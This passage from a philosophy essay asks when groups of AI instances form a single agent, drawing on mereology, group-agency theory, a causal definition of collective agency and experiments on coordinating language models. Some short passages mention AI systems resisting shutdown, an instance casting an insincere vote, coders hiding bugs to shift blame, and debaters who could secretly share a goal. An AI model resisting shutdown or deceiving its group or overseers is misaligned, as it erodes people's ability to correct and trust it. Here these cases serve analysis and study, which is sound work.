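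Thomson preferred to say that a thing has its parts *at a time*. On her definition, an object is a fusion of certain things at a time when it exists then and overlaps exactly what at least one of those things overlaps then. Given any things that exist at noon and any things that exist at one o'clock, her axioms imply that some object is a fusion of the noon things at noon and of the one o'clock things at one. A version of this for 24 different hours would provide the swarm. It would also provide an object that is a swarm at noon and a teapot at one o'clock. Universalism alone does not imply that either object exists, because it implies that any things compose something but not that the resulting object can later consist of other things.

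Neither solution covers cases where the swarm and the fusion differ only in what could have happened to them. Suppose the company cancels the project after the first hour, before it has replaced any instances. The swarm and the fusion of its ten instances then begin and end together and have the same parts throughout, so both solutions imply that they are one thing. Yet the swarm could have carried on with new members, and the fusion apparently could not. Koslicki describes the same problem with an ice sculpture and the ice in it. Thomson suggested that things are identical only if they *necessarily* have the same parts whenever either exists, which allows the sculpture and the ice to be two things.

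Koslicki rejects even this amended theory. She denies that a Tinkertoy house consists only of Tinkertoys, and she finds Lewis and Sider's case for universalism question-begging. If the swarm similarly has some ingredient besides its instances, it isn't a fusion of them even for a moment.

### Parts that are not members

A separate argument relies on the transitivity of parthood. On the hardware view, a processor is part of an instance, and the instance is part of the team's fusion, so the processor is part of the fusion. But nobody would call the processor a member of the team. Gabriel Uzquiano similarly argued that if Justice Breyer was literally part of the US Supreme Court, then so was his arm, which Uzquiano thought was plainly false.

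In *Social Mereology*, Hawley defends the view that the members of a group are parts of it. She agrees that a justice's arm is not a member of the Supreme Court but doesn't think it obvious that the arm is not a part of it. If somebody asked how many arms were parts of the Court, "eighteen" would be a better answer than "none". On her view, every member is a part, but to be a member, a part must also meet a condition that varies from group to group. Similarly, a dog's liver and its molecules are all parts of the dog, but only the liver is an organ, and it is up to physiologists to explain why.

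In some groups, the rules set the condition for membership. The Institute of Philosophy in London admits whole university departments as members, but this does not make each philosopher in those departments a member. Hawley notes that the Institute could have adopted the opposite rule. The same goes for AI teams. Suppose the planner starts three helper instances of its own. Whether they are members of the team presumably depends on factors such as whether they receive its messages and can influence its plan.

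Berrutti (2026) argued in a conference talk that no part-whole account of group agents is consistent with membership being non-transitive. She concluded that members constitute a group agent in a way that does not involve parthood. But Hawley never equated membership with parthood, so she can accept that membership is not transitive. To rule out Hawley's view, Berrutti seems to need the stronger claim that a group agent has no parts smaller than its members. That claim seems hard to support, since human agents have parts such as livers and knees. The transitivity argument shows that "member" means more than "part", but the agent could still be the fusion.

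### Part-whole accounts without fusions

The replacement of members is a more serious problem, and accepting that members are parts does not solve it. Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, holds that members are material parts of an organisation, as an engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle, and that organisations survive changes in membership. She takes an organisation to be a structure of connected roles that enough people fill, as particular onions and garlic fill the roles in a recipe. Hawley likewise doesn't assume that groups have their parts permanently or essentially, any more than dogs do. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, also holds that groups are of the same general nature as material things, and starts from there in asking how they change members.

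One can believe that the swarm is a material object whose current parts are ten instances and still doubt that universalism guarantees its existence. At half past twelve, the swarm is a fusion of those ten instances, unless it has some further ingredient. But the instances may have two fusions, one that will end when they do and one that will continue with new instances, and universalism requires only one. Tarski's axiom that any things have exactly one fusion would rule out a second, but people who think a statue is distinct from its clay usually reject that axiom.

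Harris argues in *How Individuals Constitute Group Agents* (2019) that individuals constitute a group of a certain kind by having the structure characteristic of groups of that kind. If that is right, coordinated AI instances could constitute a team while unrelated ones do not. An account like this supports the objection, because whether the team exists depends on how the instances are arranged.

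Hawley's description of the wider debate gives more support to shifting the question from existence to agency. Philosophers who deny that a group is the sum of its members don't usually deny that the sum exists. They mostly disagree about which entity has the features that people attribute to the group, so they are already asking something close to "which of these is the agent?" But some of them, including Uzquiano, believe that groups are a further kind of entity, and a universalist can still doubt that such entities exist.

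### "Agent" as a phase

A defender of the fusion could reply that "agent" works like "student". When somebody enrols at a university, an existing person becomes a student, and nothing new comes into existence. At graduation, the person stops being a student but continues to exist. In the same way, the fusion of ten unrelated instances might become an agent when somebody connects them and gives them a common task, and stop being one when the task is over. The predicate "is an agent" would then take a time as well as an object, so we would write A(x, t) instead of Ax.

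This answers an objection based on dates. If the instances start running on Sunday and somebody connects them on Monday, the team seems to be a day younger than the fusion. But enrolling doesn't make a student younger than the person who enrolled, and the fusion can likewise become a team on Monday without the team being any younger.

The reply also helps a little with a puzzle that Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds in Pettit's account. Pettit holds that a group agent comes about when individuals organize themselves and undertake to reason collectively. Townsend finds it hard to see how a collective could take that step unless it were already an agent. If agency is a phase, the fusion at least exists before it enters that phase. It cannot start the phase itself, but the engineer who connects the instances can.

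Hawley proposes a related solution for groups that have the same members. Suppose the same people sit on the board of the Massachusetts Department of Transportation, which meets on Mondays, and the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which meets on Tuesdays. Because the boards meet on different days, Leibniz's law seems to imply that they are distinct. Hawley replies that they may be one object with two roles, just as Boris Johnson was for a time both Mayor of London and a member of parliament. Johnson answered questions in the London Assembly *as* mayor, not *as* an MP, but that did not make him two people. Ten AI instances that write code in the morning and audit it in the afternoon could similarly be one object with two jobs.

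None of this helps much with the swarm. A student is a person who exists before and after being a student, but each fusion of ten instances stops working, and perhaps stops existing, when the next ten take over. At most, 24 fusions are agents for an hour each. "The swarm has worked all day" would then be true in the way that "the mayor has lived in this house since 1900" can be true of a series of mayors. That may be enough for some purposes, as new mayors have to honour contracts their predecessors signed. But no agent would both make and finish a plan that takes five hours.

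This becomes stranger if the company replaces one instance every six minutes instead of all ten at once, with each instance still running for an hour. The set of running instances then changes 240 times a day, so there would be 240 agents a day, each lasting six minutes, even though the work is more continuous than before. So the phase reply works for a team with fixed members, but the swarm also needs temporal parts or some other way to survive replacement.

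### Material plenitude

Someone who accepts that the swarm is not a fusion can still hold that it exists as automatically as a fusion does. This follows from *material plenitude*, the thesis that wherever there is a material object, there is also an object for every consistent way of fixing which of its properties are essential. A thing's essential properties are those it could not exist without. Where the statue stands, one object is essentially clay but could exist without being statue-shaped, another is essentially statue-shaped, and a third is essentially in this room and would cease to exist if moved out of it. Consistency rules out only impossible combinations, such as being essentially spherical but able to exist without a shape.

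Sider (2025), in *Plenitude and derivative ontology*, gives an exact principle of this kind. Call things without further parts atoms, and think of a possible world as a complete way that things could have been. Let *f* be a function that assigns to each possible world a set of atoms that exist in it. The set can be empty. The function *transworld-composes* an object *x* if, for every world *w*:

- when *f*(*w*) is not empty, the atoms in *f*(*w*) compose *x* in *w*;
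- when *f*(*w*) is empty, no atoms compose *x* in *w*.

On Sider's principle, every such function transworld-composes something.

To see how much this adds, treat instances as atoms and suppose that there are only two, A and B, and only two possible worlds: the actual one, where A and B cooperate, and another, where they ignore each other. In each world, the function can select both instances, A alone, B alone or neither. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 functions, or 15 without the one that selects nothing in either world. In the actual world, universalism and Tarski's axiom yield three objects: A, B and their fusion. Sider's principle yields twelve, and A and B together compose four of them. In the other world, A and B still compose one of those four, A alone composes another, B alone composes a third, and nothing composes the last. If we take that to mean that the last one doesn't exist there, it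 is essentially cooperative, because it exists only where A and B cooperate.

Sider notes that the principle might need a version that accounts for time. If functions assigned atoms to each hour in each world, one of them would select the swarm's first ten instances for the first hour, the next ten for the second, and so on. In other worlds, it would select whichever instances the company started there. Like the swarm, the corresponding object can change members and could have had different ones.

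An essentially coordinated object exists where the team is but not where the unrelated ten are, so whether it exists still depends on arrangement. A believer in plenitude can settle this just by finding out whether the instances are coordinated. On a more selective view of constitution, we would also have to find out which kinds of coordination bring a new object into existence. Plenitude also implies that the unrelated ten constitute a vast number of objects, including one that is essentially uncoordinated and would cease to exist if the ten started working together. Sider makes a similar point about social objects, saying it would be parochial to accept memes but reject "anti-memes", ideas that are conspicuously absent from the internet. We still have to ask which objects are agents, though there are now many more candidates.

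Sider points out that even universalism, which supplies enough objects, serves its usual purposes only if those objects have suitable features. Each of the regions that "the outback" might refer to, for instance, must have whatever geological features the outback definitely has. He therefore describes a range of properties that composite objects can have, roughly all those that concern the fundamental properties and relations of atoms. As a working assumption, he includes being in pain. If having a goal is also in this range, whether the swarm has a goal depends on its instances and their relations to one another and to other things. Sider leaves it to the study of word meaning to determine which object a name refers to and which property a predicate expresses, and we would need to determine both to decide whether "the swarm is an agent" is true.

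### What plenitude costs

Plenitude allows enormous numbers of objects to share the same parts at the same time, which many people find harder to believe than a fusion of a nose and a tower. It also makes the agent harder to pick out. At half past twelve, the same ten instances compose the swarm, their fusion and an object that will cease to exist at three, and all three do the same work. List and Pettit's requirement that a group agent can survive changes of members would exclude the fusion. It would less clearly exclude the object that ends at three, because that object survives the changes at one and two.

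People accept plenitude for much the same reason they accept universalism, which is to avoid both borderline existence and arbitrary cut-offs. Sider discusses Jaime Castillo-Gamboa's case of a bank customer who is interrupted halfway through signing the document that would open an account. If there are enough objects, we can say that it is unsettled whether "the bank account" refers to any of them, instead of saying that an account vaguely exists.

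Bank accounts don't seem to have weights or locations, so they probably have no physical parts, and a principle about what atoms compose doesn't imply that they exist. If Berrutti is right that members are not parts of group agents, the principle may not imply that group agents exist either. Sider proposes a different principle for such cases, *constitutional plenitude*. For every true proposition about fundamental things, there is an object whose existence consists in the truth of that proposition, and different propositions yield different objects. He uses "constitution" for a relation between propositions, not for the relation between clay and a statue. An account's existence might consist in the fact that somebody signed a document, and a swarm's existence in the fact that some instances follow a common plan. There would also be an object whose existence consisted in the fact that ten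 other instances had never exchanged a message. Sider restricts the principle to fundamental propositions partly because the unrestricted version might be inconsistent.

Accepting objects of this kind may be a smaller commitment than their number suggests. People can say that the average American family has 2.2 children without believing that this family exists in addition to the real ones. On what Sider calls the strict conception of derivative objects, the existence of such objects is no more robust than that of the average family. He leaves open, at least initially, whether ordinary composite objects are derivative in this sense.

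If group agents are fusions, universalism is enough to move the question from whether a group exists to whether it is an agent, though for groups that replace their members, universalism has to cover things that exist at different times. If group agents are not fusions, this move needs a stronger principle. Thomson's time-relative fusions would let a group replace its members, material plenitude would also allow for members that a group could have had, and constitutional plenitude might allow for groups whose members are not parts of them. A universalist who rejects all three still has to settle whether the swarm exists before asking whether it is an agent.

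## What a whole must be like to count as an agent

These principles about what exists don't settle what it takes to be an agent. So far we have used the letter A for "is an agent", but philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed different conditions for being one, and a group can meet some of them without meeting others. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements in group agency alone.

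An *agency predicate* is any expression, such as "has goals" or "acts rationally", that would make a whole an agent in some sense if it were true of that whole. The two groups of ten from the beginning can serve as test cases. One is the team of a planner, eight coders and a checker, and the other is the ten unrelated instances. Neither group's membership changes, so each group's fusion is a reasonable candidate for the agent.

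### Representations, goals and the capacity to act on them

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit require an agent to have states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it to change the world, and a capacity to process both and act on them. A state counts as one of these because of what it does, whether it is in a brain, a computer or a set of minutes. A group can therefore have a belief or a goal that its members do not all share.

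The team seems to qualify. Its plan and the checker's reports represent how far the program has got, and its goal is to finish the program. When a bug report arrives, the planner changes the plan, and a coder that may know nothing about the rest of the program rewrites a function.

The ten unrelated instances also have representations and goals, but each of these belongs to only one instance. Suppose we attribute them all to the fusion, and that one instance has discovered a serious security hole in a software package while another is recommending the package to a different user. If the fusion had the first instance's knowledge and the second's goal of giving good advice, it should withdraw the recommendation. It doesn't, because nothing one instance learns affects what another does. So the fusion fails the third condition, even if we grant that it meets the other two.

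In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects three versions of the suggestion that talk of the team's beliefs is only a manner of speaking. The first is that such talk is a metaphor, like calling the sea angry. The second is that the agency really belongs to one or more individuals, as it might if the planner made every decision and the other nine obeyed. The third is that a theory of the social world can do without group agents.

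List and Pettit's best-known argument for taking group agents literally comes from votes on connected questions. Three instances have to decide whether to release a program, and all agree that they should release it if and only if it passes its tests and is secure. They vote as follows:

| | Passes its tests? | Secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | yes | yes | yes |
| Instance B | yes | no | no |
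| Instance C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each instance is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for release and rejects the release, which is inconsistent. A group that has to act on consistent judgements therefore cannot follow the majority on every question. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it will release a program that two of its three members would hold back, even though no single member need have dictated that decision.

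In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) calls List and Pettit's position group-agent realism and describes their defence of it as influential. But in another paper, Moen disputes that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict and explain what they do, and argues that List and Pettit do not fully appreciate the implications of strategic interaction between members. This could matter in the release vote. Instance B thinks that the program is insecure and wants to stop its release. If B insincerely votes that the program fails its tests, the majority on that question changes and the group holds the program back. To predict this, we would have to know what B wanted and what it expected the others to do, not just the group's rule and its members' honest opinions. B need not be selfish, since it may only want to protect the users.

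The objection is weaker when members have no reason or no opportunity to vote strategically. Whether a group's behaviour can be predicted without following each member's reasoning therefore seems to depend on the group.

### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues want to find the units that a penalty could deter. They use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain how goals distinguish one agent from another. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. In another version, each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done, and only punishing both will deter them, so the law should treat them as one agent.

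On this test, the team is one agent if each instance is satisfied when the program works, whoever wrote it. A coder in such a team would drop its own function if another coder's was better. If each coder tries to get the best score for itself and hides bugs so that others take the blame, there are ten agents, however many messages they exchange.

The unrelated ten are harder to classify. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI system's goals to its original training data, later training in values and problem-solving, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. Ten instances of the same model from the same provider may share all of these except the last two. In discussing AI systems that resist being switched off, Arbel and colleagues argue that ending a conversation frustrates its goals if they belong to that conversation alone, but not if all instances of the model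 share them, because other instances are still pursuing them. If the goals are shared in this way, the unrelated ten belong to a single agent even though they never communicate. That agent would be the fusion of all the running instances of the model, which is much larger than the fusion of the ten.

This depends on what it means to share a goal. Two runners who both want to win a race have the same kind of goal, but one runner's victory does not satisfy the other. Likewise, each of ten instances may aim to help its own user and not be satisfied when another user gets help. In that case, they would be ten agents by the twins test.

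A count of agents could also depend on beliefs. Suppose two coders both want the program to run, but one believes that a certain library is safe to use and the other believes that it isn't. They will act differently until one tells the other what it knows. If an agent is a coherent bundle of beliefs and desires, the two are not yet a single agent. Goals may matter more than beliefs for deterring harm, but predicting what the team will do next requires both. The unrelated ten never learn anything from one another, so they would not form a single bundle even if their goals were identical.

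### Agency as successful prediction

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) try to distinguish a synchronised team from a random assortment of individuals without examining anyone's mental states. On their approach, a group is a collective agent when we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They do not claim that this is all there is to agency.

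The definition begins with a causal model of the system. The model contains variables for what happens, such as an action and the reward that follows, and each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, which specifies what the decision-maker does given what it observes. A policy may change when other mechanisms change. A thermostat that turns on the heater when the room is cold would keep doing so if somebody rewired the heater to blow cold air, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would adopt a different policy.

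The next ingredient is a *utility function*, *U*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Call a particular setting of all the other mechanisms a *context*, *c*, and let π(*c*) be the policy that the decision-maker adopts in that context. A decision variable is an agent relative to *U* if

π(*c*) ∈ argmax E[*U* | π′, *c*] for every context *c*,

where the maximum is over all available policies π′. In words, however the rest of the system works, no other policy would have higher expected utility. This standard of rationality is called best response, and the definition allows others in its place.

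To find out whether a group is an agent, one compares two models. The detailed model, M, includes the members. The simpler model, M\*, has one decision variable for the whole group. We also need a way to summarise the outcomes of the detailed model, τ, and a way to translate changes to it, or *interventions*, into changes to the simpler one, ω. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if

P(τ(V) in M after intervention *y*) = P(V\* in M\* after intervention ω(*y*))

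for every intervention *y* that the translation covers, where V and V\* are the variables of the two models. Suppose an engineer changes the reward for finishing the program. One can work out what each of the ten instances will do and summarise the result, or make the corresponding change to the one-agent model and see what the single agent does. If the abstraction is valid, both methods give the same probabilities. The group is then a collective agent if the single decision variable is an agent. Strictly, the definition applies to variables in models and not to objects, so a universalist has to add that a fusion is an agent when the variable representing its parts together is one.

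Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the *actor-critic* design, which is common in AI systems that learn from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses an action. The critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts. Neither has the actual reward as its utility, but together they seem to pursue it.

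For example, let action 0 lead to a sunny state with probability 0.3 and action 1 with probability 0.6. The alternative is a cloudy state. The system gets a reward with probability 0.8 when it is sunny and 0.2 when it is cloudy. An accurate critic predicts:

- for action 0: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38
- for action 1: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

So the actor chooses action 1. If an engineer swaps the rewards so that cloudy states give a higher reward, the predictions become 0.62 and 0.44, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that sought only the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities, so that a model with one reward-seeking agent and no critic is a valid abstraction. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested such a model in 2023 but did not argue for it.

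The translation does not cover interventions on the critic. If somebody forces the critic to always predict a high reward for action 0, the actor will choose action 0 even when action 1 yields a higher reward. The simpler model contains no critic, so it cannot represent this intervention. The actor and critic therefore count as one agent only with respect to certain interventions.

Members with the same utility function may still not make up one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 2 if both choose 1, a utility of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Two coders might face this choice if their program runs well when both use a new library, less well when both use an old one, and not at all when they use different ones. If both are using the old library, neither can gain by switching alone, so both are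 playing a best response. A single agent that controlled both choices would never keep using the old library. The one-agent model therefore makes a wrong prediction, even though the coders would pass the twins test. If each coder instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both choose the new library, and the one-agent model is valid.

### When everything is an agent

Suppose the utility function is constant, with a value of 5 whatever happens. Every policy is then a best response, since none does better than any other. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable in the model therefore counts as an agent relative to this function. A falling stone would be an agent, and so would the unrelated ten.

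So if "is an agent" means "is an agent relative to some utility function", with no restriction on the function, it is true of every fusion that a model can represent. The two readings of "there is a collective agent here" are then equivalent, because any fusion of the instances satisfies A. Since universalism guarantees that the instances have a fusion, they always form a collective agent on this definition.

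Jørgensen and colleagues comment that modelling something as an agent with constant utility leads to no false predictions only because it leads to no substantial predictions. They connect this with a familiar difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to infer goals from behaviour, which is that the same behaviour usually fits many goals.

Even a utility function that isn't constant can be uninformative. For anything that follows a fixed rule, we can write one that equals 1 when the thing follows its rule and 0 when it doesn't. A thermostat would then have the goal of following its own rule. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts, even given the same observations. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its rule stays the same when somebody rewires the heater.

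This condition doesn't exclude constant utility functions. Imagine an instance that, for no purpose, switches programming languages whenever its provider changes how it bills customers. Its policy varies with the context, and every policy is equally good relative to a constant utility function, so it satisfies the definition of a non-trivial agent. We could exclude constant functions by requiring that some policies have lower expected utility than others in at least one context, but this would still allow a function that ruled out one policy in a million in a single context. Asking how much behaviour the utility function rules out would be more informative. In the actor-critic example, wanting the reward rules out one of the two actions in every context except a tie.

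### Members that never adapt

The non-triviality condition makes it possible to prove that some groups are not agents. Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 has three assumptions:

- The simpler model is a *strong* abstraction, which means that some change to the detailed model corresponds to every possible change to the mechanisms of the simpler one.
- The summary of what the group observes loses no information.
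- Every member has a fixed policy, which stays the same in every context.

Under these assumptions, the group is not a non-trivial agent. If no member's policy ever changes, the group's joint behaviour, given its observations, never changes either, and an accurate summary cannot make it look as though it did. The assumption about lost information is necessary because a summary that omits relevant details can make a fixed policy seem to change. Suppose the summary recorded only that a thermostat took a reading and not what the reading was. If the climate became colder, the thermostat would turn on the heater after a larger proportion of its readings, so its policy would seem to have changed.

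According to Jørgensen and colleagues, results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters together pursued some other goal. The proposition would rule out such a shared goal for debaters with fixed policies, but most systems worth worrying about adapt to their circumstances.

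It does not rule out the unrelated ten, either. Each of them presumably adapts its policy when its own user's situation changes, so the third assumption is false. The definition seems to count them as a collective agent, even though it excluded the two coders who were stuck with the old library. Suppose each instance chooses the best policy for its own user, and nothing one does or observes has any bearing on another's task. Since the tasks don't interact, whatever is best for each instance's utility is also best for the sum of all ten. A model that treats the group as one agent maximising that sum therefore makes correct predictions, and the agent is non-trivial because its behaviour varies with the context.

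One way to avoid this result is to include interventions that connect the tasks. If an engineer makes a longer answer from one instance slow down another, ten separate maximisers will ignore the harm they do to each other, whereas a single agent that cared about the sum would not. The one-agent model then fails for the ten unrelated instances, but it might still work for a well-run team.

The other is to require that the one-agent model be simpler than a model of the separate agents. The actor-critic abstraction meets this requirement because it leaves out a component and still makes the right predictions. A utility function with ten independent terms doesn't, because it only rewrites the original ten agents as one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the high-level model as simple, but their formal definition of an abstraction doesn't require any particular reduction in complexity. Describing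 a group as one agent could simplify some things more than others, so the requirement would need a measure of simplicity and a decision about how much is enough.

### Countries as single agents

Few real groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely groups approximate it. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the total across all five. The benefits and harms vary between citizens.

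The researchers then changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as taxes or campaigns might, and calculated the outcome with every citizen as a separate player. They compared this outcome with the prediction of a model that treated each country as one agent with a single utility function. To translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, they trained a neural network on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline was the prediction that pollution would stay at its level from before the preferences changed.

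They tried three voting rules. Under *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under *median* voting, each citizen votes for a level and the country adopts the middle one. Under *random dictator*, the country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

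| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country-as-agent model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The errors are mean absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. Treating a country as an agent predicts well under the first two rules, but under random dictator it predicts slightly worse than assuming that nothing changes.

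The last column does not measure a country's percentage of agency. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the citizens' total utility has the same mathematical form as the utility of a single country, so the one-agent model is exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation. Under random dictator, each decision follows one person's coherent preferences, so the country acts very much like an agent on any single occasion. But it acts like a different agent every time, and no fixed set of goals predicts what it will do. Its low score seems to reflect a lack of stable goals more than a lack of rationality.

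The example is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues favor simple assumptions over realistic ones. It still shows that whether the same people are well described as one agent can depend on how they make decisions. A universalist would add that the fusion of a country's citizens is the same under all three rules.

### A test on groups of language models

Riedl (2025) asks a related question in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*: when is a group of AI instances more than a collection of individuals? In his experiments, each member of a group chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The instances could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total had been too high or too low.

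The game is difficult for instances that all think alike. If the target is 83 and all ten choose 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all then switch to 9, the total is 90, which is too high, and they can go back and forth like this forever. To reach 83, they have to split their choices correctly, for example with seven choosing 8 and three choosing 9.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the instances received only the rules and some advice on guessing. In the persona condition, each also received a character with a name, a job and a personality. In what Riedl calls the theory-of-mind condition, the instances received characters and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

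He then looked for *synergy*, information that the members of a group provide together but not separately. One of his measures is

*S* = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(X<sub>k,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>).

Here V<sub>t</sub> is the group's error in round *t*, and X<sub>k,t</sub> is how far instance *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target. I is *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *S* is positive when the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the individual guesses do, counting each guess separately and adding the results.

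Suppose two members each toss a fair coin, and V records whether the coins match. If V stays the same in the next round, knowing V gives one bit of information about the future and knowing either coin gives none, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the members instead always act alike and V records what they do, each member's action predicts V perfectly, so *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Riedl notes that overlapping information can make the score negative even when there is synergy. A closely synchronised team could do badly on this measure.

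The measure can also give too high a score if we are free to choose V. Two unrelated instances might each be either writing or waiting, with equal probability, and each have a 10% chance of switching from one minute to the next. If V records whether both are doing the same thing, it has an 82% chance of staying the same. Its current value therefore provides about 0.32 bits of information about its next value, while neither instance alone provides any. The score is positive even though the instances are unrelated. As with constant utility functions, a sufficiently artificial description makes almost any group look unified. Riedl avoids this partly by using the group's error in the task as V. One of his controls also shifts the instances' records in time, which preserves each instance's pattern but disrupts the alignment between them. The writing and waiting pair would score just as high after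 such a shift, so its score would not count as evidence of coordination.

Only about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had scores that were individually significant at the 5% level, when chance alone should produce about 5%. When Riedl pooled the groups, the evidence for synergy was very strong (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶ in each condition), but pooling can show only that there is synergy somewhere among the groups, not which groups have it. A different measure, based on how well pairs of instances predict their own joint behaviour, was significant in about 32% of groups: 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas, and 18% in the theory-of-mind condition.

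The theory-of-mind instruction had a clearer effect on how much information three members together provided about the group's next error. The amount was clearly positive with the instruction (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) and close to zero in the other two conditions. But three members predicted the error no better than the most informative pair among them, so Riedl attributes these groups' stability to alignment between pairs. Instances with personas also differed from one another more consistently, and most consistently when they had the instruction as well. Yet the groups were about equally successful in all three conditions. Synergy and overlapping information predicted success only in combination.

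Some of the findings depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and removed simple trends over time, the pair-based measure showed synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition. When he instead compared the groups with simulated players that follow the feedback without coordinating, which he regards as the stricter comparison, only the theory-of-mind condition passed. The games were also short, which makes information hard to estimate, and all used the same task.

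Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the task at most 14% of the time, compared with 51% to 75% for the other three. Instances of Qwen3 tended to reason in circles about what the others were doing, until he told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about what current systems can do.

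Synergy is not enough for agency, since a whole might have a great deal of synergy and no goals. Riedl describes it as a structural property of the relation between parts and wholes, and notes that it can arise in very simple systems, including the spread of a contagion. Still, if a group showed no synergy on any reasonable measure, it would be harder to argue that it does anything as a group.

### Degrees and cut-offs

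Some of these conditions have a yes-or-no answer once we have chosen a model, such as whether a policy is a best response or whether the one-agent model gives exactly the right probabilities. For real systems, the answer will nearly always be no, so these conditions are useful only in approximate form.

Approximation is a matter of degree. The country-as-agent model reduced the error by 88.6% under median voting, and it isn't clear whether that is enough for a country to count as an agent, or whether 60% would be. Synergy, which is measured in bits, also varies by degree. The 5% level in Riedl's tests is a convention about how much evidence to require, not a threshold for how much synergy makes a group more than a collection. List and Pettit's conditions and the twins test can also be partly met in practice. Information may reach some members of a team but not others, and a coder may care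 about the whole program but a little more about its own part.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their definition could be relaxed by accepting policies whose expected utility is within some margin, ε, of the best. If ε is zero, probably no team of AI instances is an agent. If ε is larger than the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes, every policy qualifies, and everything is an agent again. A sensible cut-off has to lie in between, but the definition doesn't determine where. It also doesn't specify how much simpler the one-agent model has to be or which interventions to use, and the choice of interventions determines whether the unrelated ten pass.

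## Borderline agents in place of borderline objects

Ordinary use of the word "agent" allows a range of thresholds for what counts as one. An invented series of cases shows that, at least for a universalist, this vagueness does not extend to what exists.

Ten AI instances together make a hundred decisions a day. A decision passes through the joint plan if the instance consults a plan that all ten share and would have decided differently if the plan had been different. In a series of cases numbered 0 to 100, the case number is the number of decisions that pass through the plan, so neighbouring cases differ by a single decision.

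For simplicity, suppose that each instance is an agent in every case and that only the fusion of all ten could be a group agent. Each precisification of "agent" sets a threshold, a whole number from 40 to 70, and the fusion counts as an agent if at least that percentage of decisions passes through the plan. These numbers are made up for illustration. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and a realistic one would depend on much more than a shared plan.

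In cases 0 to 39 the fusion meets none of the 31 permissible thresholds, so it is clearly not an agent. In cases 70 to 100 it meets all of them, so it clearly is. The 30 cases in between are borderline. In case 55, for example, the fusion meets the 16 thresholds from 40 to 55 and misses the 15 from 56 to 70.

| Case | Fusions | Agents if the threshold is 40 | Agents if it is 55 | Agents if it is 70 |
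|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 1,023 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 55 | 1,023 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 70 | 1,023 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,023 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The ten instances, treated as partless, have the same 1,023 fusions in every case, since rewriting the plan doesn't add or remove any. But there are ten agents in case 0 and eleven in case 100, and in case 55 it is vague whether there are ten or eleven.

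### Counting agents and counting objects

Suppose that there are no other agents in the world. Then we can write "there are exactly eleven agents" as

∃x₁ … ∃x₁₁ (Ax₁ ∧ … ∧ Ax₁₁ ∧ x₁ ≠ x₂ ∧ … ∧ x₁₀ ≠ x₁₁ ∧ ∀y (Ay → (y = x₁ ∨ … ∨ y = x₁₁)))

The sentence means that there are eleven agents, no two of them are the same, and every agent is one of them. Its only nonlogical term is the predicate A, "is an agent".

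A sentence that counts objects doesn't need such a predicate. As Sider points out, pure logic with an identity sign is enough to state that there are exactly *n* things, for any finite *n*. In a world that contained only our fusions, the sentence would be

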